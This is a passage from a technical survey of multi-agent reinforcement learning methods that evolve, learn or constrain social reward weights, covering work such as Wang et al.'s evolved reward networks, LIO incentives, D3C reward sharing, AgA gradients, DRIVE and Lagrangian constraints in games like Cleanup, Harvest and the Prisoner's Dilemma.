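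To reduce this problem in their tests, Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging. It finds a mix of opponents that no team can beat on average, and adding copies of a team does not affect the scores. During training, however, they still measured fitness by Elo ratings within the population.

Even agents that win against their whole population can have weaknesses that aren't reflected in their fitness. The two game testers who struggled on new maps learned to beat the capture-the-flag agents consistently when the map stayed the same, by working out which routes the agents preferred and avoiding those routes. Training had never put the agents on one map for hours against opponents who were studying them, so there was no selection pressure against predictable routes.

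Teammates in capture the flag and simulated soccer win or lose together, so researchers don't have to weigh one teammate's success against another's when they define fitness. In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent can earn more by exploiting its group, so researchers who evolve the reward weights must also decide whether fitness should measure individual or group success.

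## Evolving social preferences in Cleanup and Harvest

Years before the capture-the-flag experiments, researchers had separated the reward used to train an agent from the score used to evaluate it. They worked with single agents, for which choosing the score is simple. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried selecting rewards for Cleanup and Harvest by one agent's return and by the whole group's. The choice largely determined whether agents learned to cooperate.

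### The best reward to learn from

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start with a fitness function F that scores an agent's whole lifetime. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it:

r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

where h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly drawn environment. The designer can always include the fitness itself, paid out step by step, among the candidates. The optimal reward therefore never does worse than the fitness, and it can do better if the agent has a short life or a flawed learning method.

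In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it helped. When the incentive to avoid thirst was too strong, agents drank more but ate less.

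Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger effect in a foraging task. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears in another corridor. The agent can't see the worm from a distance, and its planning model doesn't account for where it has already looked. Its reward is a weighted sum of a reward for eating and a bonus for actions it has not recently taken in its current position.

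| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating gets stuck because its model predicts food where there is none. The best reward weights the bonus 6.7 times as heavily as eating, although the researchers judge the agent only by the worms it eats. Potential-based shaping could not fix this permanently, since it doesn't change which policy is best under the agent's faulty model. The best weights also depend on the agent's limitations, so a designer who changes the learning algorithm may need new weights. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) states the same problem, with lifetime extrinsic return as the measure of fitness.

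In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2012) extended the idea to agents with a common objective. They distinguished the reward used to evaluate the team from the rewards that guide its members. In their Food-Shelter game, two agents gather food and repair a shelter that breaks with probability 0.3 per step. Each agent learns its own weight on a bonus for visiting places it has not been to recently. In most runs, one agent learned a positive weight and explored in search of food, while the other learned a weight near zero and stayed by the shelter.

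Separate weights did slightly better than a common weight in Food-Shelter, but a common weight did better in a second game, where both agents had to corner a prey. Both beat agents guided by the team reward alone, given the same computing time per decision. When agents could plan far enough ahead, they divided the work in Food-Shelter just as well without learned rewards, which suggests that those rewards were compensating for limited planning.

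### A small network in place of a weight

Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed social reward with a small neural network. Agent i learns from its extrinsic reward plus

u_i = v_1 × max(0, W_1·f_i + b_1) + v_2 × max(0, W_2·f_i + b_2)

where f_i lists the recent earnings of all five players, with agent i's own first. W_1 and W_2 each contain five weights, one per player. Together with the two biases b and the two output weights v, this makes 14 numbers.

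Wang and colleagues smooth these earnings into a trace, as in the inequity-aversion experiments. The trace keeps 97.5 per cent of its value at each step, so an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. They call this the retrospective version. In the prospective version, the network instead receives each player's estimate of its future extrinsic rewards.

The network can express several familiar social rewards. If one unit adds up the other players' earnings and the second is switched off, the agent gives those earnings a fixed weight. If one unit measures how far the agent is behind the others' average and the second measures how far it is ahead, negative output weights produce a version of envy and guilt. Evolution could also find a social reward that nobody had proposed.

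The population had 50 agents, and the researchers drew five at a time to fill 500 games running in parallel. Population-based training copied and mutated the learning rate, the exploration bonus and the reward parameters. Mutations raised or lowered a reward parameter by 0.1, so a reward could turn into a penalty, unlike in capture the flag. Fitness was a moving average of episode returns, with each new episode given a weight of 0.1 per cent. The returns included apples and fines but not the intrinsic reward.

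### Individual and group selection

Wang and colleagues first gave each agent its own reward network and selected the network by that agent's return. They matched agents either at random or by assortative matchmaking, which groups agents with similar records of cooperation. In Cleanup, the record was how much an agent had cleaned in its last episode. In Harvest, agents ranked as more cooperative if they had earned less than their group's average.

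They then evolved the reward networks in a separate population. In each episode, all five players used the same reward network but had different policy networks. The algorithm selected policy networks by individual return and reward networks by the group's total return.

| Reward network | Groups | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | Same as above | Same as above |
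| Individual | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high return | Very high return |
| Shared, selected by group return | Random | About as high as with assortative groups | About as high as with assortative groups |

In Harvest, the group gets a return of roughly 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. The retrospective version of the last arrangement also matched the hand-tuned inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

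The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why individual selection failed under random matching. If half the population has a reward that makes it cooperate and the other half defects, cooperators earn 1.5 on average with random partners and defectors earn 3. The algorithm therefore copies the defectors' reward, even though two cooperators earn 6 between them and two defectors only 2. Defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the proportion of each, so cooperation disappears.

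If agents meet only their own type, cooperators earn 3 and defectors 1, which reverses the direction of selection. If agents meet their own type with probability q and a random partner otherwise, cooperators still earn more when q exceeds 1/3 if they are rare, or 1/2 if almost everyone cooperates. Biologists apply similar reasoning to relatives, who tend to share genes for helping. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewards for learning agents based on this idea, so that relatedness would take the place of a reward weight, but leaves testing in a more open-ended world to future work.

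A shared reward network also removes the advantage of selfishness. A selfish mutation affects all five players, so nobody is left to exploit, and the group's return falls. Selection by total return then disfavors the mutation. Agents don't need to know who is cooperative, and the researchers don't need to define cooperation separately for each game.

Assortative groups without a reward network did no better than the baseline. An agent that is rewarded only for its own apples still has a reason to stop cleaning, whoever its partners are. Selection can act only on lasting differences between agents, and an inherited reward network may provide one.

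The comparison does not show which feature of the shared arrangement mattered most, because the arrangement differed from individual networks in several ways. It used a different fitness measure, gave all players in a game the same reward and evolved rewards separately from policies. Testing individual networks selected by group return would help separate these effects. Such a network would gain nothing from exploiting its own group, but its fitness would depend mostly on what four other agents did.

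The algorithm still copied the policies of agents that individually earned the most, which in Cleanup should favour agents that picked apples over those that cleaned. Agents cooperated anyway, perhaps because the copied policies kept learning from the shared reward. But earnings were generally less equal in Cleanup than in Harvest, even when the group's return was high.

The prospective version was less stable than the retrospective one, and its agents usually earned less reward. Its social reward is useful only once agents have learned to predict their own rewards, while the retrospective version uses rewards they have already received. In Harvest, prospective agents also fined each other more often.

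### Different preferences in different games

One of the two evolved output weights was close to zero in Cleanup, while in Harvest both were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues conclude that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, while Harvest perhaps needed a more complex rule to stop agents from taking too many apples.

The weights on the players' earnings, W_1 and W_2, had no clear pattern but tended to be positive. A unit with only positive weights cannot switch on when one agent gets ahead of another, because that requires subtracting one agent's earnings from the other's. Evolution therefore doesn't seem to have produced the envy and guilt penalties. For Harvest, one possible rule with the right signs is E − 2 × max(0, E − 10), where E is the group's recent earnings. This reward rises until E reaches 10 and then falls, which would discourage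 the group from picking too fast.

Inferring a rule from the weights is uncertain. A direct test would be to train Harvest agents with the Cleanup network and Cleanup agents with the Harvest network. Plain reward sharing worked well in Guo and colleagues' open version of Harvest, so the game does not always need a complex social reward. Still, the evolved differences fit earlier experiments, where each game needed its own weights.

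### What the designers still chose

Wang and colleagues did not have to choose α and β, but they did choose the reward network's inputs. The network received only the players' earnings, smoothed at a fixed rate of 0.975, so it could not reward an agent directly for cleaning the river or leaving the last apple of a patch. The agents also knew exactly what everyone else had earned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not typical of real-world systems and suggest testing noisy or partial signals, comparable to seeing somebody smile or frown.

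The most important choice was the fitness measure. Selection by total return can favour a reward that leaves some agents with almost nothing, as can a sweep judged by collective return. Preventing that outcome requires changing the fitness measure, because evolving the reward more efficiently would still optimise for the same total.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses evolution to find how the balance between extrinsic reward and exploration bonuses should change during training.

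### Language models that write rewards

Wang and colleagues used evolution to adjust 14 numbers in a fixed formula, but a language model can rewrite the formula itself as computer code. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers should describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and let a model translate it into a reward. In one of its examples, robots are asked to work together "efficiently without collisions". That instruction does not specify how much extra speed is worth the risk of a collision, so the model has to choose that weight when it writes the code.

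Several systems combine language models with evolutionary search. In *LERO* (2025), the model replaces the random mutations of ordinary evolution by combining parts of successful reward functions and introducing variations. Its changes can be much larger than a 20 per cent adjustment. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025), which designs rewards for cooperating groups of vehicles, notes that such large changes can make the search unstable. It therefore prompts the model sometimes for small improvements to the current best function and sometimes for a different idea.

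*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* shows how a language model revised a reward in the cooking game with two chefs. The original reward gave agents 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even if it couldn't be sold. In 150 test episodes, agents trained on this reward delivered 407 soups. All were worthless, and 386 contained one onion instead of the required three.

The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, received the source code, training records and measurements of which actions the reward encouraged. Penalizing worthless soups stopped agents from making them but left the return at zero. When the model also shared the credit for placing ingredients and added a small penalty for picking up a dish too early, the return rose to 110.7. A later version also rewarded the supplier when its partner collected a valid soup, and reached a return of 128.7. In this version, a cook who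 places an ingredient earns 4.5 points and the supplier earns 1.5, so the model had in effect chosen a social weight of w = 1/3 for that event.

The same reward averaged only 87.2 when the researchers trained new agents on five fresh seeds. Its earlier score was probably partly luck, as expected when a search keeps the best of several runs. It still did better on average than the hand-made shared reward (65.6) and a reward from the same language model without the measurements (37.3). After twice as much training, its lead over a simpler language-model search shrank to 4.9 points, well within the uncertainty. The researchers ran each search only once and had to design the measurements by hand for each task.

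Language models can also search for rules of behaviour instead of rewards. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, 2026) describes evolving written norms for agents in a survival game and scoring them on a mixture of productivity, survival and conflict. The best evolved norms scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for norms written by Claude 4.5 Opus with knowledge of the objective. Somebody still has to decide how much productivity is worth relative to conflict in the score that guides the search.

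*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) tested how much the choice of score matters in Cleanup with ten agents. A language model writes one program that controls all ten, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which also used Cleanup. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly changes the first model's instructions and tools and keeps the changes that raise the score. The score was the group's total return in half the runs and the worst-off agent's return in the other half. Each row of the table averages two runs.

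| Model writing the program | Score | Group return per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

In this version, an agent loses 1 point each time it cleans, so agents assigned to clean throughout an episode keep losing points. When the score was the total, the resulting programs relied on these fixed cleaning roles. When the score was the worst-off agent's return, Claude Opus added a fairness mechanism in all four runs, usually a rota for cleaning. It never did so when the score was the total, although its general instructions were the same.

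Fairness reduced the group's return by only about 1 per cent with Gemini, but by 18 per cent with Sonnet. Gallego attributes the difference to Sonnet having more trouble programming the rotation. Because one program controls all the agents, they cannot abandon the rotation for their own benefit, as they might if each learned from its own reward.

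## Agents that learn incentives and reward mixtures by gradient

Evolutionary search tries many reward parameters and keeps the ones that work. Gradient methods instead calculate how a small change in a reward would change what the agents learn next, and adjust the reward accordingly. These methods need only one group of agents instead of a population, and the incentives develop along with the policies.

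### Two levels of learning

Suppose an agent with policy parameters θ learns from a reward that depends on further parameters η, such as a reward weight or the size of a payment from another agent. A separate objective J scores the resulting behaviour, much as fitness does in evolution. There are then two problems, one inside the other:

- Outer problem: choose η to maximise J(θ*(η)).
- Inner problem: find θ*(η), the policy that earns the most under the reward defined by η.

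Solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the agents to the end for every η, as in a sweep. Meta-gradient methods look ahead by only one policy update. If R(θ, η) is the agent's expected return under the modified reward and β is its learning rate, its next parameters are

θ′ = θ + β × ∂R/∂θ

and the chain rule gives the effect of the incentive on the objective:

dJ/dη = dθ′/dη × dJ/dθ′

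The first factor measures how the incentive changes the policy update, and the second measures how the changed policy affects the objective. The update already contains a derivative, so the first factor is a second derivative.

### One gradient step in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents reward each other and learn what rewards to give. They analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2.

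Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability 0.5, and player 1 pays it p each time it does. Cooperating then changes player 2's reward by p − 1 compared with defecting. With a learning rate of 0.1, its next probability of cooperating is

0.5 + 0.1 × (p − 1)

With no payment, this is 0.4. Each extra point of payment would have raised it by 0.1, which is the first factor in the chain rule. Player 2's cooperation is worth 2 points to player 1, which is the second factor. The derivative is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so with a learning rate of 1, player 1 raises its payment p from 0 to 0.2. The table shows what happens when both players keep updating.

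| Updates | Player 2's probability of cooperating | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

Cooperation falls until the payment reaches 1 and recovers once the payment is higher. Player 1 found this level without being given it. A payment of 1 is half of what player 1 gains from the cooperation, which matches the fixed weight this game needs (w > 1/2).

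Player 1 also paid three times as much as necessary, because its objective in this example doesn't subtract payments. Suppose it instead subtracts α times its expected payment. Player 2 cooperates half the time, so the derivative becomes 0.2 − 0.5α. At α = 1, the true cost, the derivative is −0.3 and the payment stays at zero, although paying slightly more than 1 for a benefit of 2 would be profitable in the long run. The calculation counts the benefit of only one policy update, while the change in player 2's policy lasts much longer.

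For the process to start, α must be below 0.4. If player 2 learned twice as fast, the limit would be 0.8. The right value of α therefore depends on how other agents learn as well as on the payoffs.

### Learning to pay other agents

Yang and colleagues call their full method Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a second neural network that takes in its observation and the other agents' actions and outputs a payment to each of them. The agents play an episode, update their policies using task rewards plus payments, and play another episode. Each agent then adjusts its payment network to maximise

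extrinsic return in the second episode − α × payments made in the first

In a simpler method, often called gifting, an agent can give a reward to another agent as one of its ordinary actions. Yang and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning handles this poorly because the recipient changes its behaviour only after several updates, usually in a later episode. The giver therefore gets no sign within the episode that the gift helped.

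One test of LIO used a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while other agents pull a lever, and an agent that moves without leaving loses 1. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. LIO agents came close to both totals over 20 runs. Ordinary agents never solved the game, and agents with gifting actions solved it in only some runs.

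LIO also did well in a reduced version of Cleanup, with two agents on 7×7 and 10×10 maps. One agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total return approached that of a central learner controlling both agents and was well above that of inequity-averse agents.

Yang and colleagues paired the apple picker with scripted agents to see which actions it rewarded. During much of training, it gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it rewarded misses too. Its real partner had stopped missing by then, so the incentive network probably no longer got examples of the difference between misses and successful cleaning.

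A later comparison weakens the evidence from Cleanup. Ordinary agents trained with A2C, another common learning algorithm, reached the maximum return on the reduced game without rewarding each other. In this version, episodes last 50 steps instead of 1,000, and agents cannot turn or fire at each other.

The designer still sets several values. Yang and colleagues report that α is sensitive, because too high a value drives incentives to zero before agents have learned their effect, while at zero, agents may give incentives that achieve nothing useful. They used α = 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup. In Escape Room, α was 1, but a separate Adam optimiser handled the cost, with a tenth of the learning rate used for the benefits. Adam largely cancels out the scale of a gradient, so the learning rate, rather than α, in effect set the weight on the cost.

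The designers also capped each incentive at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games. They set these caps high enough that an incentive could outweigh the reward an agent loses by cooperating. Choosing such a cap requires a rough idea of that loss.

LIO agents maximise their own returns, which does not always produce cooperation. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. The joint reward was about −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 that two LIO agents achieved. The recipient cannot refuse an incentive, and an incentive slightly above 1 leaves it hardly better off than under mutual defection.

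### Reducing the price of anarchy

In LIO, the rewards that agents give each other add to the game's total reward, because the giver's policy still learns from its full task reward. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) objects that the source of this extra reward is unexplained. Its agents redistribute the existing rewards, so the total stays the same.

The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, which game theorists use to measure how much a group loses when everyone acts selfishly. In terms of losses, which agents want to minimise, it is

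ρ = total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium / lowest possible total loss

In an equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone. A price of anarchy of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good for the group as the best possible outcome.

Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with four drivers who can each choose between two routes. If they split evenly, each trip takes 65 minutes. A shortcut then opens that is faster for each driver whatever the others do, so all four take it, and the congestion lengthens every trip to 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

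Each agent i controls a list of shares A_i1, …, A_in that are at least zero and add up to 1. It passes the share A_ij of its reward to agent j and keeps A_ii. Agent i therefore learns from

Σ_j A_ji r_j

Suppose agent 1 earns a reward of 10 and passes 20 per cent of it to agent 2, which earns 2 and passes back 1 per cent. Agent 1 then learns from a reward of 8.02 and agent 2 from 3.98, which still add up to 12. Agent 2 now has a reason to help agent 1, because it receives a share of agent 1's reward. How much an agent cares about another's reward therefore depends on how much of it the other chooses to pass on. Gemp and colleagues also tried letting agents choose how much of the others' losses to take on, but this made little progress in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

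Here each agent learns its own reward shares and can give different amounts to different agents. OpenAI Five's team spirit is a special case in which a designer sets the same shares for all agents.

Calculating the price of anarchy would require finding every equilibrium, which is impossible in most games. Gemp and colleagues instead consider only the short path the agents will follow in their next learning step. For a small enough step Δt, they prove that the price of anarchy along this path is approximately no higher than the largest value, over all agents, of

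1 + Δt × max(0, d(log f_i)/dt + ‖∇f_i‖² / (μ f_i))

where f_i is agent i's loss after mixing, ∇f_i is its gradient with respect to the agent's own strategy, and μ is a constant chosen by the user. The first term in the maximum is the rate at which the agent's loss grows as everyone learns. In their experiments, the researchers dropped the logarithm, which allows negative losses, and replaced the second term with a constant ε. Each agent then adjusts its shares to reduce

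max(0, df_i/dt + ε)

If ε is zero, an agent keeps its shares while its loss falls and changes them when its loss rises. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a successful strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The exact gradient requires differentiating through every other agent's loss, so in larger games each agent uses trial and error instead. It changes its shares slightly in a random direction, keeps the change for five to ten training steps, and moves its shares the other way if its return has fallen. This only requires the agents to report their rewards to each other.

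D3C worked well in small games. Its agents came close to the best total travel time in the traffic game, and they lowered the price of anarchy from 10/9 to 1 in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coins, where each of two agents can take coins that make the other lose 2 points, D3C agents approached the return of agents trained on the total reward. Some runs switched between cooperation and defection under various settings.

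In five-player Cleanup, D3C agents earned more than selfish ones, both as a group and individually. Agents trained on the total return always ended up with three apple pickers and two full-time cleaners. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. In HarvestPatch, the improvement over selfish agents was slow.

Noise may be part of the reason. In these three grid games, Gemp and colleagues set ε to 100, so the maximum is above zero unless the return rises by more than 100 per training step. Almost every trial therefore moves the shares away from the direction just tried, even if it helped. With their learning rate of 0.001, a trial moves the shares by 0.11 on a logarithmic scale if the return falls by 10 per step, and by 0.09 if it rises by 10. The agent can learn which direction is better only from this small difference, so it needs many trials.

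The designer also chooses the learning rate for the shares, the size and length of the trials, limits on how far the shares can move, and a penalty for giving reward away. Gemp and colleagues used extra validation runs to choose settings for Coins and Cleanup, and set the penalty to zero in every game except Coins.

Agents that look only one step ahead can also get stuck in a worse outcome here. Gemp and colleagues construct a two-player game with two stable outcomes, one with a total loss of −1 and the other −0.75. Even when the agents share everything equally from the start, they reach the worse outcome (−0.75) from three in seven random starting points. Once there, they have no incentive to change the shares, because every small step makes things worse.

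### Combining individual and collective gradients

A third method leaves the rewards alone and changes the direction in which agents update their policies. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, call it Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, or AgA. Let g be the gradients of the agents' individual losses, each with respect to that agent's own parameters, and let g_c be the gradient of a collective loss. The agents move against

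g_c + λ(g + H g_c)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss. The product H g_c is the direction in which the collective gradient grows fastest.

An example with a single variable x shows what this last term does. If the collective loss is x², then at x = 1 the gradient is 2, the second derivative is 2 and their product is 4. Both the gradient and the product push x down towards the minimum at zero. If the loss is −x², zero is a maximum. The gradient at x = 1 is now −2, which correctly pushes x away from the maximum, but the product is (−2) × (−2) = 4, which pushes x back. AgA therefore uses the gradients at each update to choose the sign of λ. Li and colleagues prove that, near a point where the collective gradient is zero, the correct sign turns the update towards the point if the point is stable and away from it if the point is unstable.

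The designer still chooses the size of λ. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 1, 100 and 1,000 and settled on 100. Ignoring the second-derivative term, the individual gradients are then weighted 100 times as heavily as the collective gradient. When λ is negative, the formula pushes each agent against its own interest. AgA is therefore difficult to interpret as a fixed degree of altruism, and λ doesn't correspond to the weight w.

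In a two-player game in which contributions to a common pool grow by half, the highest possible total reward is 3. After at most 100 updates, AgA agents reached an average total of 2.90, compared with 2.81 for agents that followed only the collective gradient and 2.32 for selfish agents. Because updates were limited, this comparison partly measures how fast the agents learned.

In Cleanup with five agents, AgA reached a total of 105, about 56 per cent more than the next-best method. It also beat the alternatives in Harvest and in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, a much larger game than those used to test LIO and D3C. In the StarCraft II battle, Li and colleagues rewarded each of ten units for the damage it did itself. AgA won 93 per cent of battles against the game's built-in opponent, 24 percentage points more than the next-best method.

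These results come from three random seeds per method, and Li and colleagues chose λ using the same games. In Cleanup and Harvest, selfish agents each had their own network, while the agents in every other method shared one, so the comparison with selfish agents does not isolate the effect of the gradient.

AgA also needs a definition of the collective loss. For Cleanup and Harvest, Li and colleagues added a fairness term based on social value orientation, multiplied by a constant. This constant is a social reward weight that AgA does not learn.

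### The cost of second derivatives

Second derivatives add only moderate computation, because software can calculate the product H g_c without building the whole matrix. In the two-player game with a common pool, an AgA update took 2.7 times as long as an ordinary one. But AgA needed only 1,389 updates, compared with 4,272 for selfish learning, so its total running time was slightly lower, at 1,035 milliseconds compared with 1,166. Following the collective gradient alone was faster still, at 910 milliseconds.

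The estimates are also noisy because agents compute them from a limited number of episodes. Yang and colleagues tested a version of LIO that used the same episode to update the policies and the incentives. Its results varied more between runs, and its agents collected less reward and gave out more incentives than necessary. Playing a second episode after the policy update helps, but it requires the agents to collect more experience.

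### Knowing how others learn

A LIO agent needs the recipient's policy and learning rule to predict the effect of an incentive. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour and simulates their updates. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, although more slowly than the original. The agents still had to know what the others observed and what rewards they received, and that they all used reinforcement learning.

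Such knowledge may be hard to get outside a simulation. AgA avoids the problem by training all agents together, so it suits a group controlled by one designer but not agents with different owners. D3C has the fewest requirements, since agents share only their rewards, but its random trials provide much less information per update.

Payments for individual actions also become complicated in large games. Willis and colleagues note that an agent must decide what it would pay for every combination of actions in every state. They prefer that agents agree once, before the game starts, to exchange fixed shares of all future rewards.

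### Payments that adjust to the size of the rewards

A learned payment can also fail when the game's rewards change. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that LIO agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its original payoffs but did much worse when the payoffs were rescaled, which left the dilemma unchanged. The cap on payments may be one reason. If all payoffs are ten times as large, a payment must exceed 10 to make cooperation worthwhile, but Yang and colleagues capped payments in this game at 3.

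Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, in which the incentive is a difference between rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it has calculated.

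Suppose one player defects and earns 0 while its partner cooperates and earns −3, which is also the partner's average. The defector sends 0, and the partner replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the partner with −3 + 3 = 0, so they have swapped rewards. Mutual cooperation still yields −1 and mutual defection −2, so cooperating is now better whichever action the other player takes. Multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies the transfer by ten.

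DRIVE has no coefficient to tune because its formula fixes the size of the transfer. Altmann and colleagues prove that the transfer makes cooperation individually rational in any Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that learning agents will always learn to cooperate. The method also relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly. In the example, a defector that claimed to have received a reward of −3 would transfer nothing.

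*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses fines instead of payments. Each agent learns to recognise which actions by others reduce its own reward, and fines the agents responsible according to how harmful the actions are. It fines an agent less often if earlier fines did not reduce that agent's defections. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in Coins faster than D3C agents.

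The designers still set the maximum fine and its cost to the punisher separately for each game. They set both to 0.4 in a version of the Stag Hunt, 1.1 in Coins and 2.1 in a snow-clearing game. For a five-player game where players contribute to a common pool, Tang and colleagues calculate that the fine must exceed 0.1. In their experiments, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when the cost of punishing was at most 0.4, while a fine of 0.3 did so at every cost they tried, up to 1.4.

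Adapting the frequency of fines made almost no difference to the collective return, which was 24.63 in Coins with adaptation and 24.62 without it. The collective return excludes the fines and the cost of imposing them, so it does not measure how much the agents saved by punishing less often. Removing the learned recognition of harmful actions reduced the return to 0.01.

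## Replacing the weight with a constraint

A designer who tunes a reward weight often wants a particular result, such as a minimum return for every agent, and adjusts the weight until the agents produce it. With constrained optimisation, the designer specifies the result and an algorithm finds the weight. The designer still has to choose the required level, but this is often easier than choosing a weight because the level is in units such as apples or points.

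### A weight that adjusts itself

Suppose the designer wants to maximise one return, V_0, while another return, V_1, stays at or above a level c:

maximise V_0(π) subject to V_1(π) ≥ c

where π is the policy. The usual method combines the two returns in a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_0(π) + λ × (V_1(π) − c)

The number λ, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. While λ stays fixed, λc is a constant, so the agent is simply learning from a weighted sum with weight λ on the second reward. After each round of training, however, the algorithm measures V_1 and updates the weight:

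λ ← max(0, λ − η × (V_1 − c))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while V_1 is too low and falls when V_1 is higher than required.

Suppose an agent puts effort x into cleaning. Its own return is 10 − x², another agent gains 4x from the cleaning, and the designer wants the other agent to get at least 8. For a given λ, the agent's best effort is x = 2λ. The table shows what happens with a step size of 0.05 if the agent finds its best effort after every update.

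| Updates | λ | Agent's own return | Other agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 9.36 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 8.36 | 5.12 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 7.54 | 6.27 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 6.05 | 7.95 |

The multiplier settles at 1, where the other agent gets exactly 8. If the designer measures the other agent's return in units ten times smaller, the requirement becomes 80 and the multiplier settles at 0.1, but the agent behaves the same way. With a fixed weight of 1, the same change of units would have led the agent to put in ten times as much effort.

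The step size still has to be chosen carefully. In the smaller units, it has to be a hundred times smaller for λ to approach its final value at the same rate. In the original units, a step size of 0.3 makes λ jump back and forth between 0 and 2.4. But *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, points out that the step size affects only how well the algorithm solves the problem, whereas changing a fixed weight changes the problem itself.

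Algorithms usually change λ more slowly than the policy, so that the agents have time to respond. *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation* (2026) describes gradually raising λ in ground and satellite networks until the agents satisfy all constraints. If no policy can satisfy them, λ grows without limit. Proofs about these methods therefore usually assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) makes this assumption for several agents with shared constraints.

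### Balancing curiosity against the task

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, used a multiplier to set the weight on curiosity for a single agent. A curiosity reward helps in games where points are rare, but it can distract the agent in games where points are easy to find. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), lets curiosity guide the agent only if it costs no extrinsic reward in the end:

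maximise J_E+I(π) subject to J_E(π) = the highest possible J_E

Here J_E is the expected extrinsic return and J_E+I also includes the curiosity reward. The highest possible score in a game is usually unknown, so EIPO trains a second policy on extrinsic reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. If π_M is the mixed policy, which learns from both rewards, and π_E is the extrinsic policy, the problem becomes

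min over α ≥ 0, max over π_M, min over π_E of J_E+I(π_M) + α × (J_E(π_M) − J_E(π_E))

The multiplier is α, which is unrelated to the α used for envy and the cost of incentives in earlier sections. The mixed policy in effect learns from the curiosity reward plus (1 + α) times the extrinsic reward. A point of curiosity reward therefore counts 1/(1 + α) as much as a point of extrinsic reward, which is two thirds at α = 0.5 and a quarter at α = 3.

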